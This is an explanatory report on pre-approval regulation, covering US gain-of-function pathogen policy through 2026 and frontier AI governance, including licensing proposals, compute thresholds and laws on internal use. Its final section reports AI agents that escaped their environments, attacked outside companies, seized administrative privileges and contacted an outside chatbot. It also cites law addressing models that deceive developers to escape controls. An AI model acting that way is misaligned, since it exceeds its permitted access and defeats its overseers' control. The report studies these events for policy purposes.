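In May 2024 the White House replaced the separate policies with a single one. Category 1 covered certain experiments with listed agents whose results someone could misuse. Category 2 covered work that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential. NIH told its grant recipients that researchers had to check whether their work fell into either category when they applied for funding and throughout the project. The policy required special review for more studies, but it was narrower than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed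 many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which reproduces a *Science* report.

Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old rules but regretted that the government would not tell the public more about risky projects. According to an article from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers similarly considered the existing restrictions insufficient and expected the new policy to provide strong oversight.

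The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a stricter replacement within 120 days and suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) reproduces the definition that the NIH used in June, which covered research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". Several scientists found the order's wording vague and too broad. Lipsitch cautiously supported the new rules, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

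The deadline passed in September without a new policy. Reason (2025) found signs that the NIH was still funding risky virus research. The replacement policy came more than ten months late.

### Seven outcomes and one further condition

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July 2026, although the White House released it on 28 July. It replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies. Research is "dangerous gain-of-function" only if it meets two conditions. It must involve at least one of seven outcomes:

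1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it or making vaccination against it less effective
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing the hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

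The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to an area such as public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is an uncontrolled outbreak that fills so many hospital beds that the health system stops working properly.

This second condition should exclude many ordinary experiments. A researcher might make a harmless bacterium resistant to an antibiotic to study how resistance works. That would achieve the third outcome but would not normally threaten a country's hospitals. According to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the benefits of research that contributes to drugs, vaccines and other medical countermeasures.

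Earlier policies relied heavily on lists of agents, but the 2026 definition applies to any biological agent, so the government can cover one that nobody has yet listed. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move towards judging research by its potential consequences. The policy explicitly includes mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. The new definition is harder to apply than a list, though, because experts may disagree about what an experiment could do.

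The amount of oversight depends on how likely the dangerous result is:

| Expected result, if serious consequences are possible | Treatment under the policy |
|---|---|
| Experts consider the outcome possible but highly unlikely | Outside both definitions |
| Experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome | "Potential" dangerous research, which needs independent review before federal funding |
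| Researchers seek or achieve the outcome, or there is a "substantial risk" of it | No federal funding |

The policy gives no number for "non-trivial" or "substantial". If experts estimate a 10 percent chance that an experiment will make a virus more transmissible, one reviewer could reasonably send the proposal for further review and another could reject it. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from an American research institute, recommends that agencies adopt objective and transparent criteria for these decisions.

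### From the researcher's attestation to the audit

Before applying for federal funding, the lead researcher must determine whether the project meets either definition and confirm the answer in writing. An official the institution appoints for this purpose then certifies the application.

If the project may meet either definition, the researcher and an institutional review entity prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The review entity needs at least five members with relevant scientific expertise, none of whom may have a conflict of interest in the research. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents but, unlike the rules for biosafety committees, doesn't require any outside members.

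The funding agency checks the researcher's answer and can identify a danger that the researcher missed. If the agency wants to fund a potentially dangerous project, the researcher and the review entity must produce a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Both go to a single independent review body, whose members should include specialists in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. The review body should make its recommendation within 90 days where feasible. In a declared emergency, or for research critical to national security, officials can request a review within 30 days.

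The 2017 committee could recommend funding for a dangerous experiment if the benefits justified the risk, but the new review body must make sure that the project does not count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The mitigation plan therefore has to change the experiment itself to avoid the prohibited outcomes, not just add better locks and air filters.

Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, argued that funding agencies would no longer review their own research projects, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of a report from *Science*. The new arrangement is only somewhat more independent than the old one, because the funding agencies set up the review body, government officials can sit on it, and it can only make recommendations to the agency.

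After a project receives funding, the institutional review entity checks the mitigation plan at least once a year. Changes to the plan need the funding agency's approval. If the research changes in a way that could make it more dangerous, the researcher should stop and tell the institution and the agency, which then decide whether the project needs another review.

A stricter rule applies if the work may have become prohibited research, including through an unexpected result. The researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The rule is important because no reviewer can foresee every result, but it depends on the researcher recognising the danger and reporting it, and the researcher may lose the project by doing so.

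The review body may audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. In these statements, researchers declare that their work is not dangerous. At a 25 percent audit rate, a researcher who made one false statement a year would have about a 58 percent chance of at least one audit within three years (1 − 0.75³). But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit far fewer statements.

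Violations can lead to an immediate loss of funding and a ban of up to five years on receiving federal life sciences money. These penalties can also apply when a researcher fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous research. Institutions must accept that compliance affects the government's decision to pay them. This makes it easier to sue over false statements under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. The threat is serious for a university with hundreds of federal grants, and it gives researchers a strong reason to report borderline work or avoid it.

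### Private funding and computational research

Under the policy, an institution that receives federal funds for life sciences must check all of its life sciences research against the definitions, including privately funded projects. Each year, it must report potentially dangerous and prohibited work to its main federal funder. But the prohibition covers only federal funding. The policy strongly encourages, but does not require, institutions to stop dangerous research that they fund in other ways.

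A company that takes no federal money has even fewer obligations. The government encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that not doing so could affect future grants and contracts. If the company wants neither, the warning gives it little reason to comply. It must still obey laws that apply regardless of funding, such as those requiring registration for select agents. The policy states that only new legislation could ban all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States.

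The rules for research abroad are stricter in some respects. Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or work outside the United States by institutions or people of concern, even if the experiment is safe. In other countries, agencies must assess whether a risky project has adequate oversight.

The policy treats purely computational research more lightly. It doesn't prohibit using software to design a new biological agent unless the project involves a foreign entity of concern. If a proposal includes plans to make the agent, the full rules apply. The line between designing an agent and making it is fairly easy to check. It makes sense if the main danger is a leak, because a computer file cannot infect anybody by itself.

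The line works less well against deliberate misuse, because someone else could steal or download the design and make the agent in a laboratory that ignores the policy. In 2022, the advisory board was already considering software that could help a pathogen spread faster, according to Zimmer and Mueller. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will set up a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, but the policy doesn't outright prohibit using AI in dangerous biological projects.

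### The missing review body and guidance

The government had 90 days to establish the independent review body. Counting from the policy's date, the deadline was 18 October 2026, although 虎嗅网 gives 26 October, 90 days after the public release. For agency guidance, one part of the policy allows 120 days, until 17 November 2026, and another allows 180 days, until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day limit.

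By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have announced either the review body or the NIH's guidance. It may have made progress in private, but researchers still had no public procedure for getting a borderline project approved.

The delay matters because the 2025 suspension remains in force until both the guidance and the review body exist. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects the NIH suspended in 2025 would stay on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. The disease can be deadly, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it with antibiotics, so scientists don't normally expect the bacterium to cause a sudden pandemic. Tuberculosis research may still fall under the third outcome, for example if it examines how the bacterium becomes resistant to a drug. The missing guidance should help determine whether such a study could have significant negative societal consequences.

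### Objections from both sides

Some virologists and biosafety experts think the policy covers too much. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the government intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. According to 虎嗅网, the NIH also suspended some studies of antibodies against deadly viruses, even though these studies didn't involve working directly with the pathogens. Gronvall also points out that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results. Similarly, AI developers can't always predict what a training run will produce.

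Lipsitch has supported tighter control for more than a decade, but he also finds the wording uncertain. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him as saying that the possible ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". This criticism is more damaging because he supports regulation. Strict rules might be worthwhile, but if researchers can't tell whether the rules apply, some may abandon useful experiments while less cautious colleagues carry out dangerous ones.

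The experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) argue that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks. For instance, a study of how a virus might escape existing vaccines could help manufacturers prepare a better one, but it might also fall under the second prohibited outcome. The policy doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, and its definition lets reviewers consider these benefits. How much this protects vaccine research will depend on the agencies' guidance.

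Wain-Hobson considers the loss of preparedness exaggerated. In *Headwinds and harm*, he accuses the policy's opponents of confusing ordinary gain-of-function research, which he accepts, with the dangerous kind. He also supports work with dangerous natural viruses, because people are already exposed to them. He challenges his opponents to name a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from deliberately making a pathogen more dangerous. The challenge is fair, but the standard is demanding, because basic research often contributes to a product indirectly and many years later.

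Wain-Hobson also welcomes the new definition. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he argues that no set of lists can cover everything that biological research may produce, so borderline cases need individual review. This is a good reason to use judgment in addition to a list, but it doesn't show that the government had to stop using listed agents as a trigger for review. The government could have kept automatic review for known dangers and added a broader category for new ones.

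Critics of the earlier rules have a stronger case on who made the decisions. An agency that had supported a line of research for years decided which of its own projects needed outside review, and it referred very few. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, calls for an independent commission with final authority over these grants. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill from Republican senator Rand Paul and Democratic senator Gary Peters, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Because the board would be established by law, a later president would find it harder to abolish than the review body in the 2026 policy, which exists only through executive action.

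## AI from 2023 to mid-2026: safety levels, compute thresholds and laws on internal use

In 2023, people who wanted rules for frontier AI began borrowing the idea of licensing from nuclear power and graded safety levels from biology. They also proposed compute thresholds that work much like those for chemicals. Lawmakers later adopted thresholds and reporting duties, but as of mid-2026 no EU or American law required a developer to get permission before training a frontier model or using one internally.

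### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He also proposed independent audits and safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) summarises his idea as a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI.

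Two months later, Markus Anderljung and many co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons for acting before harm occurs: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that governments could see what companies were building, and enforcement, possibly through licences.

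In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included licences for advanced models. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) described how such a system might use separate licences for hardware, training and deployment. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, would need a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith opposed licensing deployment alone because that would come too late to prevent theft during training.

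Other proposals took American drug regulation as their model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define "approval regulation" as a regime in which a company must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. They doubt that AI yet meets the conditions that make this work for medicines. A medicine is an identifiable molecule, whereas an AI model is easy to modify. Doctors have also studied many of the ways medicines can do harm, such as liver damage, and nobody has a comparable record for AI.

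Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI, and they ask whether it should begin with training. An unreleased model can be more dangerous than a failed drug sitting on a shelf, because a thief can copy the model's weights and use them.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving advice on weapons that was too unreliable to use or no better than a search engine's. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it had limited ability to act autonomously. Anthropic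 left the higher levels to be defined later.

Each level had containment measures, which addressed the danger of merely possessing a model, including theft and escape during internal use. It also had deployment measures, which addressed active use by both Anthropic's staff and its customers. The policy could therefore require precautions for a model that Anthropic never released.

A biologist can usually look up an organism's risk group before ordering a sample, but Anthropic had to find out how dangerous a model was while making it. Its 2023 policy called for tests at least every three months and whenever "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. A model that went from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would pass only one fourfold checkpoint, at 4 × 10²⁵, so a new ability could appear well before the next test.

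Anthropic revised the system in October 2024 so that the levels described sets of safeguards and a separate list of capabilities determined which set a model needed. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Stix and colleagues point out that a 2025 version of the policy listed autonomous AI research among these capabilities, which matters for models used inside the company.

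In the strongest part of the original policy, Anthropic promised to stop training if it could not provide the safeguards that a more capable model required, and not to resume until it could. This resembled a hold point, except that Anthropic itself wrote the conditions, judged whether it had met them and could change them.

Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the same argument applies to every company in a close race, so a promise to pause would fail when it was most needed. By contrast,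 an American university that abandoned its biosafety level to keep up with a faster rival could lose its federal grants.

### Compute thresholds from 2023 to 2025

Governments needed a trigger that a company could check before training, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. They chose the amount of computation. For pre-training, engineers often estimate it as:

*operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens*

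A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than three times the European threshold but about a third of the usual American one.

| Rule | Computation that triggers it | Main duties before release |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results |
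| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Have a safety protocol, cybersecurity and a means of shutdown before training |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report on risks from internal use |
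| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Nearly the same as SB 53, plus registration |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government their planned and current training above 10²⁶ operations, their protections for the training process and the weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would need about 12 days at full capacity to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the government could have learned about the equipment before anyone used it for a large training run.

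The order required companies to report to the government but not to get its permission. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that reporting could lead to stricter rules. A company would first notify the government of a large training run. Later it would have to submit a safety case, as nuclear operators do, and eventually it might need approval, as researchers do for some high-risk biological experiments. Instead, President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

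California's SB 1047 would have gone further than the federal order. Before training a covered model, a company would have needed protection against theft and misuse, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before using the model for anything other than training or evaluation, the company would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties. If the risk was unreasonable, the company could not have used the model for those other purposes, even internally. The bill didn't require an official's approval, but it came closer to regulating training and internal use directly than any of the American laws that followed.

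Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether anyone would use a model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. The second objection is reasonable for a model that helps a bank assess loans, but it doesn't address theft during training or an agent that escapes from the developer's network.

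The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, which allows them to correct some of the threshold's errors once someone notices them.

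### The dispute over internal use in the EU

The EU AI Act clearly applies to a frontier model that a company sells in the European Union. Whether it also applies to a model that a company uses only internally depends on two distinctions. The Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which combines a model with software that makes it usable. It also distinguishes "placing on the market", which means making something available in the EU for the first time, from "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's own use.

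Article 2 covers systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but it mentions general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market. Stix and colleagues read the article as also covering models put into service, which goes beyond its wording. Kwon and Casper reach a similar result with a more careful argument. They argue that an internal model that does real work usually needs tools and access to the company's computers, so the company has built a system and put it into service. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats a model inside such a system as if the company had placed it on the market.

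Developers could reply by citing the Act's research exceptions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release. A company might therefore argue that an in-house model that helps design its successor is part of its research.

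Kwon and Casper read the exceptions more narrowly. In their view, Article 2(8) covers work before any kind of deployment, including internal deployment, so it stops applying once the company relies on the system. Article 2(6) exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but a model that speeds up commercial product development has another purpose.

Recital 97 states that the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This exemption might cover an in-house coding agent, but the recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The better reading is therefore that the duties cover a frontier model used internally, although recitals only help to interpret a law and can't create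 a duty that its articles lack.

Even the broad reading has a geographic limit, because the definition of putting into service refers to a company's own use "in the Union". If an American developer runs an unreleased model on American servers for its American staff, the Act may not apply to the model until the company brings it to Europe.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) explains how companies can comply with the Act, and many of its commitments apply before release. Signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle". They must re-evaluate a model when its training compute, the compute it uses to answer or its access to tools passes certain thresholds. They must also report serious incidents, including those involving unreleased models within the Act's scope.

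But signatories must give the authorities a detailed report on a model's capabilities and safeguards only when they place the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper found that regulators would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. Even a description of excellent procedures would not show regulators what the model can do.

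### State laws on internal use

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, avoids the European dispute by naming internal use. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and gives large developers separate duties for models they use themselves. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also review its assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it "extensively" internally.

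The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the office about. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report their concerns.

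New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has almost the same provisions on internal use as SB 53, but shortens the normal deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, it requires large developers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew the registration every two years. It lacks SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. Illinois SB 315 also covers internal use.

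The California and New York laws resemble OSHA's rules for chemical plants more than reactor licensing. They require a developer to assess the danger and describe its precautions, but not to persuade an official that the risk is acceptable. A developer could break these laws by concealing a risk or failing to follow its published framework.

### Three gaps in the rules of 2025

Kwon and Casper compared the EU, California and New York rules with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They described the rules as of January 2026 and identified three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that fall behind changing models, and a shortage of information.

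The scope problem in California and New York comes largely from the word "extensively", which neither law defines. A week's trial by 20 researchers probably isn't extensive use, but using the model to write code for the whole company probably is. Between these cases, a developer could reach different answers depending on whether it measured use by hours, users, computing power or the importance of the work. The federal bill has a more serious problem. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but it would ban only the deployment of models that break its rules. Because the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, the ban could not stop internal use.

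Assessments become outdated because a company can change an internal model at any time. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools in February. By March the system may be much more capable, even if no single change was large. In the United States the company sets its own criteria for which changes require a new disclosure, and the next periodic summary may arrive weeks later. The European code requires an update when the company has reason to believe that its earlier safety argument no longer holds, but the company again makes that judgement.

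Reactor owners also judge many of their own changes, but they start from a safety analysis that the regulator has reviewed. An AI developer under the state laws has no such baseline. Adding up small changes would help only if the developer or an outsider had first established what the model could do.

Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem in the federal bill. Regulators could demand almost any information from a covered developer, but they would first need to know that the developer was covered, and outsiders can't see that an internal model exists. This is a bigger problem with unknown newcomers than with today's largest companies, but regulators may not know which models even a well-known company has, or what to ask for. New York's registration requirement identifies the company but not its models. The quarterly reports are summaries without the underlying test data, and neither state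 has an independent way to check them.

Kwon and Casper also consider possible remedies, but do not recommend one. A law could apply when a model does work that the company depends on, has access to sensitive computer systems or runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria are closely tied to the danger, but regulators would have to rely on the company's description of how it uses the model. A threshold for the total computation a model uses in operation would be easier to verify, but a harmless model that answers millions of simple questions might exceed it.

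### The Apollo Research review

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research looked for earlier rules on products not yet on sale. They narrowed seven fields down to biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, then concentrated on cases where a company could use a dangerous product before releasing it and the law already regulated that use.

The review shows that American agencies in several fields have for decades controlled dangerous products before sale. It can't show that governments usually do so, because the researchers selected only regulated cases.

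The three main examples also vary in strictness. A laboratory must register before possessing a select agent, and a company normally needs a permit for larger field trials of a new pesticide. The research exemption for new chemicals doesn't require a permit or a notice, but Stix and colleagues count it as regulation because the company must still assess health risks and warn the people exposed. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to evaluate its internal model and inform its staff, but would not need permission.

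One proposal to limit internal access to AI models draws on the caps that apply when a company test-markets a new chemical. A developer could similarly state how many employees and other AI systems may use a model. Capping the number of users is a weaker safeguard for AI, however, because a single agent that can change important code could do more damage than a thousand employees who can only ask the model questions.

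An appendix discusses reactors and experimental aircraft. The aircraft rules are a useful comparison because a prototype can hurt people on the ground during testing. Under American rules, a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before it flies a new design for research. The aircraft may not carry paying passengers and must normally stay away from densely populated areas. These restrictions let the manufacturer learn from real flights while exposing fewer people to danger.

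The review also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws and found that "deploy" could often include internal use. Colorado's AI Act defines the word as using a high-risk system, and several federal bills explicitly mentioned internal use. But many of the texts were only proposals, and their duties often addressed other problems, so even a broad definition of deployment would not always help. Stix and colleagues give the example of a Washington bill on automated decisions. If a developer used AI to assign tasks to its engineers, the bill could have prohibited the system from discriminating among them, but it would have done nothing to stop the same system from stealing its own weights.

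### Misleading nuclear comparisons

Many critics reject licensing because they reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero argue that making nuclear weapons requires processes that nuclear power does not, such as enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas the same AI model can help design a medicine or a poison. AI development is also more dispersed. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. Anyone can copy a published model, while moving a reactor across a border is hard to hide.

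AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium. Advanced chips are the closest match, but smugglers have taken many of them to China, and better algorithms can reduce the number a developer needs. The value of AI also rises gradually with its performance, whereas a single old nuclear bomb can transform a country's position in the world.

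These objections are strong against a treaty that tries to stop AI from spreading, but weaker against a domestic licence, which has a more modest purpose. A reactor licence protects the people around a particular plant even if another country builds dangerous reactors. Similarly, a rule on internal use could reduce the chance of an accident at an American developer without preventing anyone abroad from training a model. Hatz found that works on domestic safety form a separate and fairly new part of the nuclear literature. These works mostly concern risk management, inspection and learning from accidents, and Hatz describes them as quite optimistic.

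The critics themselves accept some kinds of prior control. Klyman and Piliero want companies to assess the risks of advanced commercial systems in secure facilities before deployment, which they compare to the rules for gain-of-function research. AI Frontiers recommends the US Food and Drug Administration as a better model than nuclear non-proliferation, and that agency is best known for requiring approval before companies can sell drugs.

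Belfield disputes the claim that the inputs to AI are too dispersed to control. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips have only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He accepts that his proposals would be less compelling if developers found much more efficient algorithms or learned to spread large training runs across many sites. In that case, licensing might still work for well-known companies but would miss more of the other developers.

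### Protection for large companies

A licence can also protect established companies from competition. Smith warns that excessive or complicated rules could keep a few powerful firms dominant. Altman's support for licensing in 2023 added to this concern because OpenAI was a leading developer and could have afforded the lawyers and safety staff a licence would require. He told senators, however, that the rules should not hold back smaller companies and researchers.

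The usual reply is to exempt everyone below a high threshold. Belfield estimated that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. He argued that compliance would cost them little compared with development. A start-up that adapts an existing model for lawyers or doctors would normally stay far below the threshold.

The exemption becomes less reliable as computing gets cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million and one of 10²⁵ costs about $14 million. If the price of computation fell by three-quarters, the smaller run would cost about $3.5 million, which many start-ups could afford. Belfield therefore expected thresholds to rise over time. SB 1047 added a minimum training cost for the same reason, and SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies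 with large revenues.

An exemption for small companies doesn't help a new competitor that has just reached the frontier. It would have to pay for the same tests as its rivals, with less money and no history with the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell note that a good reputation with a drug regulator can improve a company's chance of approval and shorten the wait. They also suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few companies, because officials can keep track of them all. Some concentration may therefore make licensing easier to run, even if it harms competition. The frontier is already concentrated without licensing, mainly because training is so expensive, so a licence would probably add to the concentration without being its main cause.

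### Free speech and control over models

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which prevent speech before it happens. A requirement to get permission before training or releasing a model could be a prior restraint if the code, the model or its output counts as speech.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. The courts that heard the case accepted that his source code was a form of expression, but the dispute ended without a Supreme Court ruling. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them, read them and use them to exchange ideas. They think it probably doesn't protect weights,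 because nobody discusses a model's billions of numbers one by one, and the numbers serve as instructions for a machine rather than information for a reader.

A licence could survive even if a court disagreed about the weights. Mark and Scher distinguish a ban on publishing particular information, which courts almost never allow, from an administrative licence with procedural safeguards. The agency would need clear standards and would have to decide promptly. The applicant would need access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. An 18-month review, the length now allowed for new reactors, might not be prompt enough.

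The result would also depend on what the safety tests target. A rule that applies regardless of a model's message only has to serve an important government interest, and American courts have upheld several restrictions on what software does. A rule aimed at particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons, must meet a much stricter standard. Critics can argue that almost every rule for language models is aimed at content, because the models produce text and safety training can change the opinions they express. Mark and Scher reply that the government has a compelling interest in preventing mass casualties, but they acknowledge that some courts may find the risk of loss of control too speculative.

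Both authors work for organisations concerned with AI risk and consider approval rules sound policy, so opponents would probably give the free-speech objection more weight. But much of that objection concerns what a model communicates to the public, so it is weaker against a rule on internal use, where an agent that edits a company's code has no public audience. A limit on training is harder to classify, because researchers could argue that it stops them from running code they have a right to write.

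Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a greater obstacle to licensing than free speech law. A federal agency would need Congress to authorise a major new licensing system. The agency would then have to write detailed rules through procedures that can take years, during which developers may release several generations of models.

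## AI since July 2026: incidents inside developers and proposals for prior approval

Until the summer of 2026, the case for regulating AI training and internal use rested mainly on forecasts and small experiments. Then models in training or testing at several developers accessed outside computer systems without permission. The companies interrupted some of their work, and politicians and developers proposed federal rules that would apply before a model has any customers.

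### The incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic's agents also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments, according to *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, lists Meta among the companies whose models broke their developers' safeguards.

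OpenAI had a warning days before the July attack on Hugging Face. On 4 July its agents caused a service outage inside the company, and staff discovered that the agents had gained administrative privileges. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI revoked the privileges, repaired the system and continued training.

The July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research requires federally funded biologists to stop immediately when their work may unexpectedly have become prohibited. No comparable rule required OpenAI to stop after the outage. A pause might have prevented the attack, but only if investigators had used it to discover that the agents were working together, which OpenAI did not yet know.

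### What the developers stopped

In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Under the company's safety framework, a model at this level can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any activity with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

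After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the training run and announced a wider pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

On 28 September OpenAI said that safety cases should precede further reinforcement learning on frontier models. A safety case for a training run would have to show that the run is acceptably safe, given the model's abilities, the tools it can use and the barriers around it. A nuclear operator makes a similar argument about its plant, but has to convince a regulator.

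OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a new procedure that divides work into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The reviews work as hold points, but a review between stages would not have prevented the July attack, because it happened during research. The evidence that OpenAI requires before and during training matters more for that kind of incident.

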